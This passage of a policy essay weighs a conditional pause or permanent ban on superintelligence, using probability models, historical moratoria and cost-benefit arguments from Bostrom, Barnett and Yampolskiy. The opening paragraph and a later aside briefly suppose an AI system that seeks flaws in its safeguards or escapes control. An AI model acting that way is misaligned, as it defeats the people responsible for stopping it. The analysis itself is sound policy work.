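If a system is not trying to escape, it will not search for flaws in its safeguards, so an ordinary failure rate is a better guide to the risk. The argument is therefore much stronger against locks and off switches than against alignment. A developer relying on alignment would still have to show that the system was aligned and would remain so.

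People also do not have to run a machine indefinitely. A regulator could license a system for five years and then require its owner to shut it down, which is close to Melo and colleagues' idea of machines that always stop. The risk would still accumulate if people replaced each system with another, and anything a system had built might outlast it. But people would have regular opportunities to stop, and the total risk would depend on how often they chose to continue.

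The larger problem with the argument is that a permanent ban can fail too, and a ban that has to work perfectly forever is also a perpetual safety machine. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that someone secretly built a superintelligent system, then by the same arithmetic the ban would probably fail within a century, and sooner if enforcement became harder, as Yampolskiy expects.

Neither option is free of risk, so governments have to compare the risk of an approved system with the risk that a ban fails. That comparison does not support refusing every system that isn't perfectly safe, but it could still favour a ban, perhaps by a wide margin, because today's estimates of the risk from an approved system are so uncertain.

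### Why nobody may ever know

People can fail at a problem for a very long time whether or not it can be solved, so the length of the failure is little help in judging which is the case. For more than two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, until Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it cannot be done. Mathematicians also failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, until Anthropic announced a proof in 2026 that, if it holds, shows the problem could be solved.

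Lindemann could prove that squaring the circle is impossible because geometers had defined exactly what counted as a construction. A similar proof about superintelligence would need an equally exact definition of C. It would cover only the kinds of system that the definition described, and somebody could always propose a new kind. No proof could establish that C will remain impossible in practice, because nobody knows what tools people will have in a century.

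A simple model shows how belief might change during a pause. Suppose that there is a 50 percent chance that C is achievable. If it is, researchers succeed at a steady rate of 10 percent a year, so the expected wait is ten years. If it is not, they never succeed. The chance that an achievable C is still undemonstrated after *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*), or about 37 percent after ten years. Bayes' rule then gives:

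P(achievable | no success after *t* years) = 0.5e^(−0.1*t*) / (0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.1*t*))

The denominator is the chance that the pause is still in force. The table also gives the results for a success rate of 1 percent a year, with everything else unchanged. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate or the chance that C is achievable.

| Years without success | Belief that C is achievable (10% rate) | Chance the pause is still in force (10% rate) | Belief that C is achievable (1% rate) | Chance the pause is still in force (1% rate) |
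|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 68% | 48% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 57% | 45% | 91% |
| 30 | 5% | 52% | 43% | 87% |

At the faster rate, thirty years of failure would leave most people fairly sure that C was impossible. Their belief that C was possible would take about 46 years to fall to 1 percent and would never reach zero. At the slower rate, thirty years of failure would hardly change anyone's mind. An optimist could therefore explain any amount of failure by saying that the problem was harder than expected, and might be right.

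The expected wait is ten years if C is achievable, but the expected duration of the pause is infinite because half of the possible outcomes last forever. This average is less informative than it sounds, because any chance of an endless pause makes it infinite, even for someone who is 99.9 percent sure that C is achievable.

The chance that the pause never ends is a better guide. In this model, it equals the initial chance that C is impossible. Someone who was 90 percent sure that C was achievable would expect a 10 percent chance of a permanent ban and a 50 percent chance that the pause ends within about eight years. Yampolskiy, by contrast, told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of aligned, controllable AI from 1 percent to perhaps 2 percent, so in his view the pause would almost certainly be permanent.

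Real pauses can also end because people give up. If the pause in the first version of the model had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, its expected duration would fall from infinity to about 29 years. It would have a 58 percent chance of ending in collapse and a 42 percent chance of ending because someone had demonstrated C. So a rule designed to last until superintelligence was safe would, more likely than not, end while superintelligence was still dangerous or before anyone knew whether it was safe.

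The model also treats the success rate as constant. A pause would lower the rate if it blocked safety research, and might raise it if it freed researchers and money for safety. The rate could also fall over time if researchers tried the most promising ideas first.

### A hidden ban or the right result

Critics can object that a pause with an impossible exit condition is a permanent ban under a more appealing name. The name matters because people may accept a delay but not a ban. Bryson Gillette's poll offered the two as separate answers, and each had many supporters. If campaigners believed that C was impossible but presented the rule as a pause, people who wanted only a delay would be consenting to a ban they had not chosen. This makes it easier to understand why Ball preferred a petition that simply said "never".

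The charge does not apply to Yampolskiy, who told Fridman about the permanent ban in the same answer in which he proposed the condition. His rule forbids people to build superintelligence until they have the required capabilities, but it does not require them to develop those capabilities, so it does not order anyone to do the impossible.

Defenders can also say that the rule gives the right result either way. If people can make superintelligence safe, they get it later, and if they can't, nobody should build it. Authorities would keep a bridge closed permanently if no engineer could make it safe to cross, and few drivers would object.

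This defence works only if safety really requires C. Suppose the law requires a proof of zero risk, and developers could reduce the yearly risk of catastrophe to one in a billion but never to zero. The pause would be permanent even though most people might consider the system safe enough, a sign that the legislators had asked for too much. Now suppose the law requires only that authorised people can reliably stop the system, and this proves impossible. Almost nobody would want to build such a machine, and a good rule ought to ban it permanently.

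Most of the theorems concern excessive demands, ruling out a perfect method for checking every program and perfect control by literal command. None of them proves that people could not reliably stop one carefully designed system. Anyone who defends a permanent ban on the grounds that safety is impossible therefore needs evidence about more modest requirements, and most of that evidence will have to come from engineering.

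C might also be achievable but never demonstrated, which neither side should want. The pause would then look the same as one that was permanent for a good reason. In the model, if researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of demonstrating C when it is achievable, a pause that has lasted thirty years has only a 5 percent chance of blocking something that people could do safely. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, that figure rises to 43 percent. Thirty years of failure would not be enough on its own to justify continuing the pause.

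## Why temporary bans outlast their reasons, and rules meant to prevent it

A pause can become permanent even if researchers meet every condition the law sets for ending it, because the people with the power to lift it might refuse or never decide. This danger is political, so theorems about the limits of computation have no bearing on it. The evidence comes from earlier bans on other technologies, some of which ended within months while others have lasted half a century.

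### Barnett's forecast

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) contrasts moratoria that were quickly lifted with those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. Barnett's examples of the first kind include the 1974 halt to some genetic engineering experiments and the 2014 American pause on gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more infectious or deadly to study it. His examples of the second include the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he says became a treaty in 1963.

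The nuclear example fits neither class well. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed, so the moratorium had already collapsed when governments signed the treaty, which still allowed underground tests.

Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will impose legal restrictions, with no fixed or predictable end date, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with leaving it alone. He defines advanced AI as a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

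The estimate includes restrictions that end after eleven years and strict regulations that nobody ever called a pause, so it is not the chance that a pause becomes permanent. Barnett does not find it particularly plausible that people would prevent AI forever. When a reader thought he was saying that a short pause would very likely become indefinite, he replied that he had called this only "somewhat plausible".

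Barnett describes three ways an indefinite pause could happen. Governments could write one into law from the start. They could also extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to close every reactor. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, which he thinks is partly why American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. A reader disputed the last example, blaming the difficulty of managing huge construction projects more than the regulations.

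Barnett expects an extension partly because nobody knows how to prove a new system safe, and he doubts that companies could do so in decades, "or perhaps even centuries". Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring something less than proof. His other reasons would apply even if somebody had met the exit condition. Some people might want to keep a pause introduced for safety because they want to protect jobs or like things as they are.

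A long pause could also make ending it look more dangerous. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halved every two and a half years during a ten-year pause, the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing at the end. Governments that expected a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ended might extend it, which would make the eventual jump larger.

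Several readers thought a pause was more likely to fail than to become permanent. One expected AI development to spread to the countries with the laxest rules until other governments felt they had to resume. Barnett argues that a pause lasting more than a few decades might require a global police state, but Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first. Another reader gave each of ten countries a 20 percent chance of joining a pause and multiplied these together, which gives about one chance in ten million that all ten would join. That calculation is too pessimistic because the decisions are not independent. As someone replied, every government would be looking at much the same evidence about AI.

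David Manheim, another participant in the debate, objected that experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they learned to use them safely, while restrictions on everything else continued indefinitely. Barnett answered that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. They disagreed partly about the word "moratorium", since permanent licensing is not a permanent ban if developers can get a licence. But Barnett also asked how anyone would decide when enough alignment research had been done. He expects a significant fraction of people to say "not yet" at every point, so a pause that can be lifted only by broad agreement may never end.

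### Six moratoria

| What stopped | What was supposed to end the halt | Who judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some genetic engineering experiments, 1974 | A better understanding of the hazards, or ways to contain them | The scientists involved | Most work resumed in 1975 under safety precautions |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | A new government policy | Federal officials | The government lifted the pause in December 2017 |
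| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | A review by 1990, then a three-quarters vote for new catch limits | Member governments | Still in force |
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of the waste | The state's Energy Commission, with a check by the Legislature | Still in force |
| Sulfide mining in Wisconsin, 1998 | Evidence that similar mines had run, and stayed closed, without pollution | The state's environmental regulator | Legislators repealed the rule in 2017 |
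| Civil supersonic flight over the United States, 1973 | No formal condition | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The FAA proposed repeal in 2026 |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to voluntarily postpone genetic engineering experiments that might create dangerous new organisms. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The people who judged the danger were largely those who wanted to do the experiments, which probably helps explain why the halt was so short. It is also a reason not to treat the end of the halt as independent evidence that the experiments were safe.

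Federal officials ended the gain-of-function pause, which covered certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS, when they adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments one at a time. This condition was institutional, like the one for the Sanders–Casar pause, and didn't require anyone to show that the research was safe. Meeting it still took more than three years. Lifting a pause may not settle the matter for good, since an executive order in May 2025 again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written another policy.

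Whaling is the clearest case of people changing the requirements for lifting a ban. The International Whaling Commission agreed to review its moratorium by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Its scientists developed a formula for setting catch limits that would not deplete whale populations, and the chair of its scientific committee resigned in 1993 when member governments would not adopt it. The governments accepted the formula the next year, but refused to use it until they had also agreed on an inspection system, which they never did. By then many of them opposed whaling however many whales there were. Norway hunts legally because it objected to the moratorium, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial hunting.

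California's condition is the closest of the six to a capability-based pause. According to *AB 2647* (2026), from the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, partly because states may judge the economic risk of having nowhere to put the waste. The Energy Commission has never found that a suitable disposal method exists. The federal government was supposed to start taking spent fuel in 1998, but its plan for a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada ran into technical and legal trouble.

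Half a dozen bills to get round California's nuclear ban have failed in the past twenty years, according to *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that defends the ban. Another bill began in early 2026 as an exemption for advanced reactors, and the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* suggests the exemption would have covered nearly any new design. ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reports that legislators turned the bill into a study. CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026) records that it became law on 30 September. The law leaves the ban unchanged and gives the commission until January 2028 to assess what nuclear power could contribute.

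Whether this ban has outlasted its reasons depends on why legislators passed it, which the wording alone cannot establish. If they were worried about waste, the problem remains and the rule is working as written. If they mainly wanted to stop nuclear power, the condition gave them a respectable way to do it.

Wisconsin's law, commonly called "prove it first", put the burden of proof on mining companies, much as Yampolskiy would put it on AI developers. The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) covered sulfide ores, which can release acid into water. An applicant had to identify a comparable mine in the United States or Canada that had run for at least ten years without polluting water, and one that had been closed for at least ten years without polluting water. Applicants could not use the worst polluted sites as examples, or mines whose owners had disappeared and left nobody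 liable.

Legislators had passed the law by 29 votes to 3 and 91 to 6, with Scott Walker among those in favour, according to Sierra Club's *History and background*. As governor, he signed its repeal on 11 December 2017. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017) reports that regulators had never made a final determination that any applicant met the law's test. Critics therefore called the law a ban in disguise. Walker spoke of jobs and the state's mining heritage. The repeal has since taken effect, according to Axley's *Recent Updates to Wisconsin’s Mining Law Have Taken Effect*.

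The ban on supersonic flight is the best evidence that a rule can continue after someone has solved the original problem. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to protect people from sonic booms, the thunder-like noise of an aircraft flying faster than sound. In 1973, researchers could not say how loud a boom people would tolerate, and the technology to monitor booms was poor, so the FAA banned the speed instead of the noise. It allowed test flights with special permission, partly so that someone could one day show that a supersonic aircraft need not be heard on the ground.

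On 10 February 2025, Boom Supersonic flew faster than sound using a combination of speed, altitude and weather that bends the boom back up into the atmosphere. An executive order that June told the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land. In 2026 the agency proposed allowing supersonic flights that raise the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. The public could comment until 17 August, and the old rule was still in force a week later, according to DLA Piper (2026).

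Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* points out that the FAA wants to lift the ban before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new technology. The FAA chose a limit intended to keep the boom from reaching the ground at all, leaving at most a low rumble, and the quieter-boom designs that NASA is studying would stay illegal for now. The lack of testing would be a serious objection if the FAA planned to allow those quieter booms. A regulator can sometimes avoid the difficult question of what is acceptable by setting a strict limit that the technology can still meet.

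### How a ban outlives its reasons

A voting rule that makes a ban hard to adopt can make it just as hard to end. The whaling moratorium needed three-quarters of the votes cast and passed by 25 to 7. Ending it takes the same majority, so if the same 32 countries voted, nine could keep it in place. If an assessment board needed four-fifths of its 20 members to approve a superintelligent system, any five could block it. That is reasonable if all the members judge only safety, but a member who opposes the technology for other reasons can cast the same vote.

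People may also come to benefit from a pause. Workers would keep jobs that AI might have taken, and a country that was behind would want more time to catch up. A company that had finished its best model before a cap on training would be safe from new competitors. All of them could oppose ending the pause without dismissing safety, by finding fault with each new safety case, and some of the faults would be real.

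In California, opponents of the ban may also face little immediate demand for new plants. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate the original agreement to close the state's last nuclear plant, says that no utility or independent power producer there has had any interest in building more. A ban can survive with little support when nobody has much to gain from lifting it. Superintelligence would be different, because companies expect enormous profits from it and rival states fear being left behind. A pause on AI would therefore probably give way to pressure to resume sooner than the whaling and nuclear cases suggest, at least if developers believed they could build a system safely.

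A halt can also stop people from gathering the evidence that would justify ending it. The sponsor of California's 2026 study complained that state energy agencies left nuclear power out of their 2021 plans for clean electricity because the moratorium made it illegal. That left legislators with less information about what the state was giving up under the ban. The FAA's special permits allowed evidence to be gathered by making Boom's demonstration legal. Wisconsin avoided the problem by accepting evidence from other states and Canada, but under a worldwide ban on superintelligence there would be no other place to get it.

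The authorities may raise the standard after someone has met it, as whaling governments did when they added inspection. They may have good reasons, because researchers who study AI during a pause will find faults that nobody had thought to test for, and an honest assessor would want to add tests for them. But an assessor who intended never to approve anything would also add tests, and outsiders might not be able to tell the difference. Standards can also become looser. The Sierra Club complains that Wisconsin's regulator let applicants use two different mines, one for each ten-year test, when legislators had meant a single mine to pass both.

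A ban may also cover more than the danger. The FAA banned supersonic speeds because it could not reliably control noise, so even a supersonic aircraft nobody could hear was illegal without a permit. Scher and colleagues would limit computing power because nobody can measure danger directly. If researchers found a safe way to train a system with 10²⁵ operations, training it would still be illegal until someone changed the limit.

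### Why these cases give no probability

Four of these six halts lasted at least two decades, but the share among all moratoria may be lower, because long bans are more likely to still be in force and so are easier to find. Suppose governments begin ten moratoria every year, nine lasting one year and one lasting fifty. After fifty years, about 59 would be in force at any time, and 50 of those would be fifty-year bans. Someone who looked only at bans in force would conclude that 85 percent of moratoria last for decades, when the true figure is 10 percent.

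Even a random sample of six bans would be weak evidence of how often such bans last. If four of the six had lasted for decades, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 22 to 96 percent. These six were not chosen at random, and people could reasonably classify them differently. Wisconsin's law might count as a lasting ban or as one that eventually ended, and a three-year funding pause might or might not count as short.

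The cases also differ from a pause on superintelligence, and the differences could matter more than the similarities. A polluted river or an outbreak could do terrible harm, but people could still change the rules afterwards, which may not be true after a disaster with superintelligence. Whaling is the only one of the six cases where the rules had to bind many governments at once, and the governments most determined to hunt found ways to continue. The cases are good evidence that a temporary ban can outlast its reasons in each of these ways. But any percentage for AI based on them is mostly a judgement, as Barnett implicitly concedes by giving a wide range.

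### A date that ends the halt, or a vote to renew it

A backstop date is the most direct way to keep a halt from becoming permanent, because the halt lapses unless legislators renew it. The risk is that they fail to renew it for reasons unrelated to the danger. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress had not renewed it, and no finding that the weapons had become safer was required.

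The model from the discussion of impossibility shows how risky a backstop could be. In that model, the required capability has a 50 percent chance of being achievable. If it is, researchers succeed at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, which leaves about a 14 percent chance (e^(−2)) that they have still not succeeded after 20 years. A backstop at 20 years would therefore have a 57 percent chance of lifting the halt without a demonstration (50 percent plus half of 14). In 88 percent of those cases (50 out of 57), the capability would be impossible. The backstop would mostly release developers from a condition they could never meet, and only occasionally rescue a technology that people could have made safe. If the rate of success were 1 percent a year, the 88 percent would fall to 55. These results support a backstop only if the condition demands more than safety needs, or if assessors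 are likely to ignore a good demonstration.

A date doesn't guarantee an end either. Germany's moratorium was supposed to last three months, and the government replaced it with something longer.

Periodic renewal votes would let legislators keep a halt that still made sense, but each vote would also be a chance to end it by mistake. If a justified halt had a 90 percent chance of surviving each vote, it would have a 53 percent chance of surviving six votes five years apart, and about a 4 percent chance of surviving thirty annual votes. Renewal can also become routine. In 2015 Congress used a spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of human embryos with edited genes, and it has repeatedly renewed the restriction since.

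A safer version would require a vote but continue the halt if the vote failed or never took place. Legislators would have to review the evidence regularly, and a deadlock would not legalise superintelligence by accident. This would make the halt less likely to last through neglect, but would do little to stop determined opponents from blocking its removal indefinitely.

Legislators could also combine a minimum term with a condition, for example by banning superintelligence for at least ten years and keeping the ban until someone demonstrates that it can be controlled. The ban is then less likely to be lifted too early, because a company cannot rush a weak safety case through in the first year. But the minimum term does nothing to stop the ban from becoming permanent. It also delays the benefits if researchers succeed quickly, and may give funders less reason to support their work until the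 term is nearly over.

### Lifting in stages and keeping research going

Ending a halt in stages would reduce the sudden jump that Barnett fears. If the same money bought 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause, regulators could raise the ceiling in four steps, doubling it each time. A cautious government might approve a small increase even if it would refuse a large one. The scientists at Asilomar similarly matched precautions to the risk of each experiment, and American officials later relaxed the rules as the feared accidents did not happen.

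This makes a permanent ban less likely partly by making approval easier, so it also raises the risk of going too far. Each step may look harmless compared with the last, and officials who had approved three would find it awkward to refuse the fourth. Genetic engineers could learn from a small accident and tighten the rules, but AI regulators might not have that chance if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly. Regulators could reduce the danger by requiring new evidence for every step and automatically lowering the ceiling again after a serious failure, although lowering it would not remove a system that had already escaped.

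Paying for safety research during the pause is one of the few remedies that could reduce both risks. It makes a genuine demonstration more likely and helps assessors recognise a false one. The money has to go to the obstacle named in the exit condition. California, for example, has ordered a study of nuclear power's costs and benefits, which may change legislators' minds but won't produce a place to put the waste. Safety research can also make AI more capable, so it would be safest to start with existing models and limit who can use the results.

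### Fixing the test and letting people ask for a ruling

A law could fix the tests in advance, so that nobody can add a requirement merely because a developer has met the old ones. This addresses what happened with whaling. It also raises the risk of lifting the ban too early, since a fixed test would miss any danger discovered later, and developers would have years to learn how to pass it. As a compromise, the law could fix the maximum acceptable risk and the procedure but allow new tests, provided that assessors publish the evidence for each one and use it only to check for faults that could push the risk above the limit. They could keep the test questions secret.

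Finally, developers or independent scientists could have a right to petition for a review and receive an answer by a deadline. This would stop officials from keeping a ban simply by never looking at the evidence. A single review adds little risk if the assessors may still refuse, but repeated reviews add more. If an unsafe design had an independent 10 percent chance of passing each review, it would have a 65 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. Petitioners should therefore have to bring substantially new evidence, and assessors should count earlier failures against a design.

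California's law sets out an unusually careful procedure to follow a successful review. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2*, the Energy Commission would report its finding to the Legislature and could license new plants 100 legislative days later, unless either house voted to reject the finding. That house would have to give its reasons and, where possible, explain how the commission could fix the problem. If the commission reached the same conclusion again, only a statute passed by both houses could stop it from licensing plants. The law requires a demonstrated and approved disposal method, but not a working disposal site.

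If the Legislature did nothing, the ban would therefore end, whereas the halt in S. 4214 would continue until Congress expressly voted to end it. One house acting alone could delay the end of the ban but not prevent it. Yet the procedure has not been used in half a century, because it begins only when the commission makes its finding, and the commission cannot do that until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of the waste.

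## What a permanent ban would cost, and what lifting too early would cost

California could stop approving new nuclear plants in 1976 because it had other ways to make electricity. Critics of a permanent ban on superintelligence think it would do far more harm, since they doubt that anything else could do what superintelligence might do. Supporters reply that lifting a ban too early could kill everyone. Both could be right, so people have to weigh the benefits lost each year under a ban against the risk of human extinction if it is lifted too early.

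### The losses critics expect

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders–Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), by ITIF president Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. Castro calls AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative. He also expects China to keep developing AI despite the ban and gain a strategic advantage.

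The benefits people can already see come from existing systems, which a ban on superintelligence could leave in use. Gains from systems that nobody has built are speculative, as are the risks. Castro's point about China is a good objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to an enforced worldwide ban. He also describes the bill as a sweeping ban on future advances, but the finished bill would let developers resume work on systems short of superintelligence once the new department's rules were in place. The permanent loss would therefore be whatever only superintelligence could provide.

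That loss might still be enormous. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett writes that many economic models imply AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer, because it could substitute for human labour. He also expects it to speed up cures for disease and ageing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case about the deaths a delay might cause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Yampolskiy and Hunt have used, because someone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient is also likely to die without the operation, but more slowly.

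A ban would not cause all of those 62 million deaths a year. Superintelligence might fail to cure ageing, and any cure would take time to reach everyone. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from AI just below human level to need long clinical trials.

### A break-even calculation

A simple illustration shows how much risk these benefits might justify. Give a catastrophe a value of 0, a world in which the ban holds a value of B, and a world in which superintelligence succeeds a value of V. If the risk of catastrophe is *r*, lifting the ban now is worth (1 − *r*)V on average. That is better than never lifting it when:

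*r* < 1 − B/V

If success is ten times as good as life under the ban, lifting the ban now beats never lifting it at any risk below 90 percent. If success is only 1.5 times as good, the risk has to be below 33 percent.

Bostrom's simplest model is the same calculation in years of life. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them an average of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 97 percent. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would more or less cure ageing.

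Yampolskiy could accept Bostrom's figures and still want the ban. On his podcast, Lex Fridman puts Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 99.99 percent or more, and says most engineers he talks to estimate it at 1 to 20 percent. An engineer who gave an estimate in that lower range and still wanted a permanent ban would have to disagree with Bostrom's values or think his model leaves something out.

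One such objection is that extinction may not be the worst outcome. Yampolskiy also worries about futures in which everyone wishes they were dead. If V is 10 and B is 1, valuing the catastrophe at −10 instead of 0 lowers the break-even risk from 90 to 45 percent. He also thinks people might lose the work that gives their lives meaning, which would make even a successful outcome less valuable.

### What narrow AI could replace

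Yampolskiy's main answer to concerns about what people would lose under a ban is that narrow AI could provide most of the benefits. He would build separate systems for separate problems. For example, he regards ageing as a biological problem that people could solve "using a system which doesn't also play chess".

If he is right, B, the life expectancy under a ban, is much higher than Bostrom assumes. If narrow AI raised it to 700 years, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 50 percent. Bostrom accepts that slowing aging without superintelligence would make delay less deadly. He writes that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now.

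How far narrow systems could go depends on the benefit:

| Benefit | What narrow systems could do | What might need a general system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures | Most of the work | Little |
| New drugs | Suggest molecules and predict side effects | Choosing what to investigate and making sense of surprises, which scientists do now |
| A cure for ageing | Help with one disease or process at a time | Combining findings from many fields, if human scientists can't |
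| Enormous economic growth | Automate particular tasks | Replacing people in nearly every job |
| Preventing wars and other disasters | Detect a new virus or forecast a storm | Advising on decisions that mix science, politics and human motives |

The economic gains Barnett describes would be the hardest to get from narrow AI, because they depend on machines that can replace human labour in general. Thousands of narrow systems could cover much of the economy, but a program that chose among them and combined their results would start to look like a general system.

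The prospects are better in medicine, where human scientists can do the general part of the work, though probably more slowly than a superintelligence would. A reader of Barnett's essay guessed that ending ageing might take 50 to 100 years with superintelligence and more than 1,000 under a pause. Nobody has a good basis for either figure, but for people who hope to live until ageing is ended, the difference between them is most of what they would lose under a ban.

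A general system does not have to be superintelligent. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing general models, so they could keep some of the benefits in the right-hand column too. They would still lose the benefits that neither today's models nor narrow systems can provide, and that loss is probably larger for economic growth than for medicine.

### Lifting now, later or never

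Supporters of a pause often say that people can reverse a delay but not extinction. This is a good reason to wait when in doubt, although the delay is irreversible for anyone who dies during it. It also favors a ban that can be lifted later, since a permanent ban would be irreversible too.

The break-even calculation leaves out the option to wait. Suppose V is 10, B is 1 and the risk today is 50 percent. Lifting the ban now is worth 5, more than never lifting it. But if a pause would cut the risk to 5 percent, waiting is worth 9.5, minus whatever people lose during the delay.

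The pause might also become permanent. Ignoring the cost of delay, waiting in this example is better than lifting the pause now if the chance of a permanent ban is below 53 percent. For someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk from 10 percent today to 1 percent, that chance has to be below about 10 percent. People who already think superintelligence is fairly safe therefore have much more reason to fear that a pause will never end.

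Bostrom's next model includes the deaths that occur during a delay. It assumes that each year safety work cuts the risk by the same proportion and one person in 40 dies. Suppose that proportion is a tenth. If the risk is 50 percent, waiting a year lowers it to 45 percent and raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent. This relative increase of 10 percent easily outweighs the 2.5 percent of people who die. If the risk is 10 percent, waiting a year raises the chance of success only from 90 to 91 percent, which does not outweigh those deaths.

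In general, the model recommends launching when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*). Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *k* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The launch levels below follow from this formula, and the waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
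|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If safety research makes no progress, launching at once is the best choice in the model unless the risk is above 97 percent, because waiting gains nothing. Yampolskiy's rule would never allow a launch without progress, because nobody would demonstrate the capabilities it requires.

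The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom chose this rate to give an average of 40 more years of life, but most people alive today will die later than a constant rate implies. If 0.8 percent of people die each year, which is close to the true rate, and safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, then under the formula it is best to launch when the risk is about 6 percent instead of 19. A pause that began at 20 percent would then last several years instead of eight months. The true death rate would rise as today's population aged, so this correction matters less for long delays.

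The results also depend on how much people value years in the distant future. If they discount each future year by 3 percent, the break-even risk for launching now, compared with never launching, falls from 97 to 44 percent. A permanent ban is then the best option in Bostrom's tables when the risk is 50 percent and safety research makes no progress. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 72 percent.

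In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study. The best pause then often lasts between a few months and a few years, and comes after developers have built the system but before they deploy it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice works only if the system is safe to keep and study in a laboratory, and many supporters of a ban think that even building it is too dangerous.

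Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model, and the results support ending a pause on a condition rather than a date. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He points out that no fixed delay can do this. But his standard for launching is very different from Yampolskiy's. Across eight scenarios with testing, the average risk at launch ranged from 4 to 21 percent.

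### People who do not exist yet

These models count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped establish longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. In a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing that future by one percentage point. If humanity's future would last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years.

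This argument supports waiting a very long time, but it counts against a permanent ban. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach most of that future, never building it would also lose most of that future. Barnett finds it somewhat paradoxical that people who care about humanity's long-term potential would push for a regime that might permanently limit it. Those people could answer that humanity might achieve much of that potential without superintelligence, only more slowly.

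Barnett also doubts several assumptions behind the 2003 argument, including that settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one and that replacing everyone alive with other people would be no loss. The argument also assumes that a long delay would not make the eventual civilisation worse. Barnett replies that if human values could survive a million years of cultural change, it is unclear why people should worry so much about giving AI slightly wrong values.

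*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that almost nobody would accept devastating losses over the coming decades because of a calculation about the next billion years. That is a good reason to distrust calculations on that scale. But people don't need a forecast that long to care whether their descendants will be alive a few generations from now.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against other dangers that build up while people wait, with humanity's survival as the goal. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and warned that people who cared mainly about their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

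A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that people alive today do care about humanity's future, and that by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not see counting only existing people as a complete view, but thinks it may be part of a better one.

### Refusing the gamble

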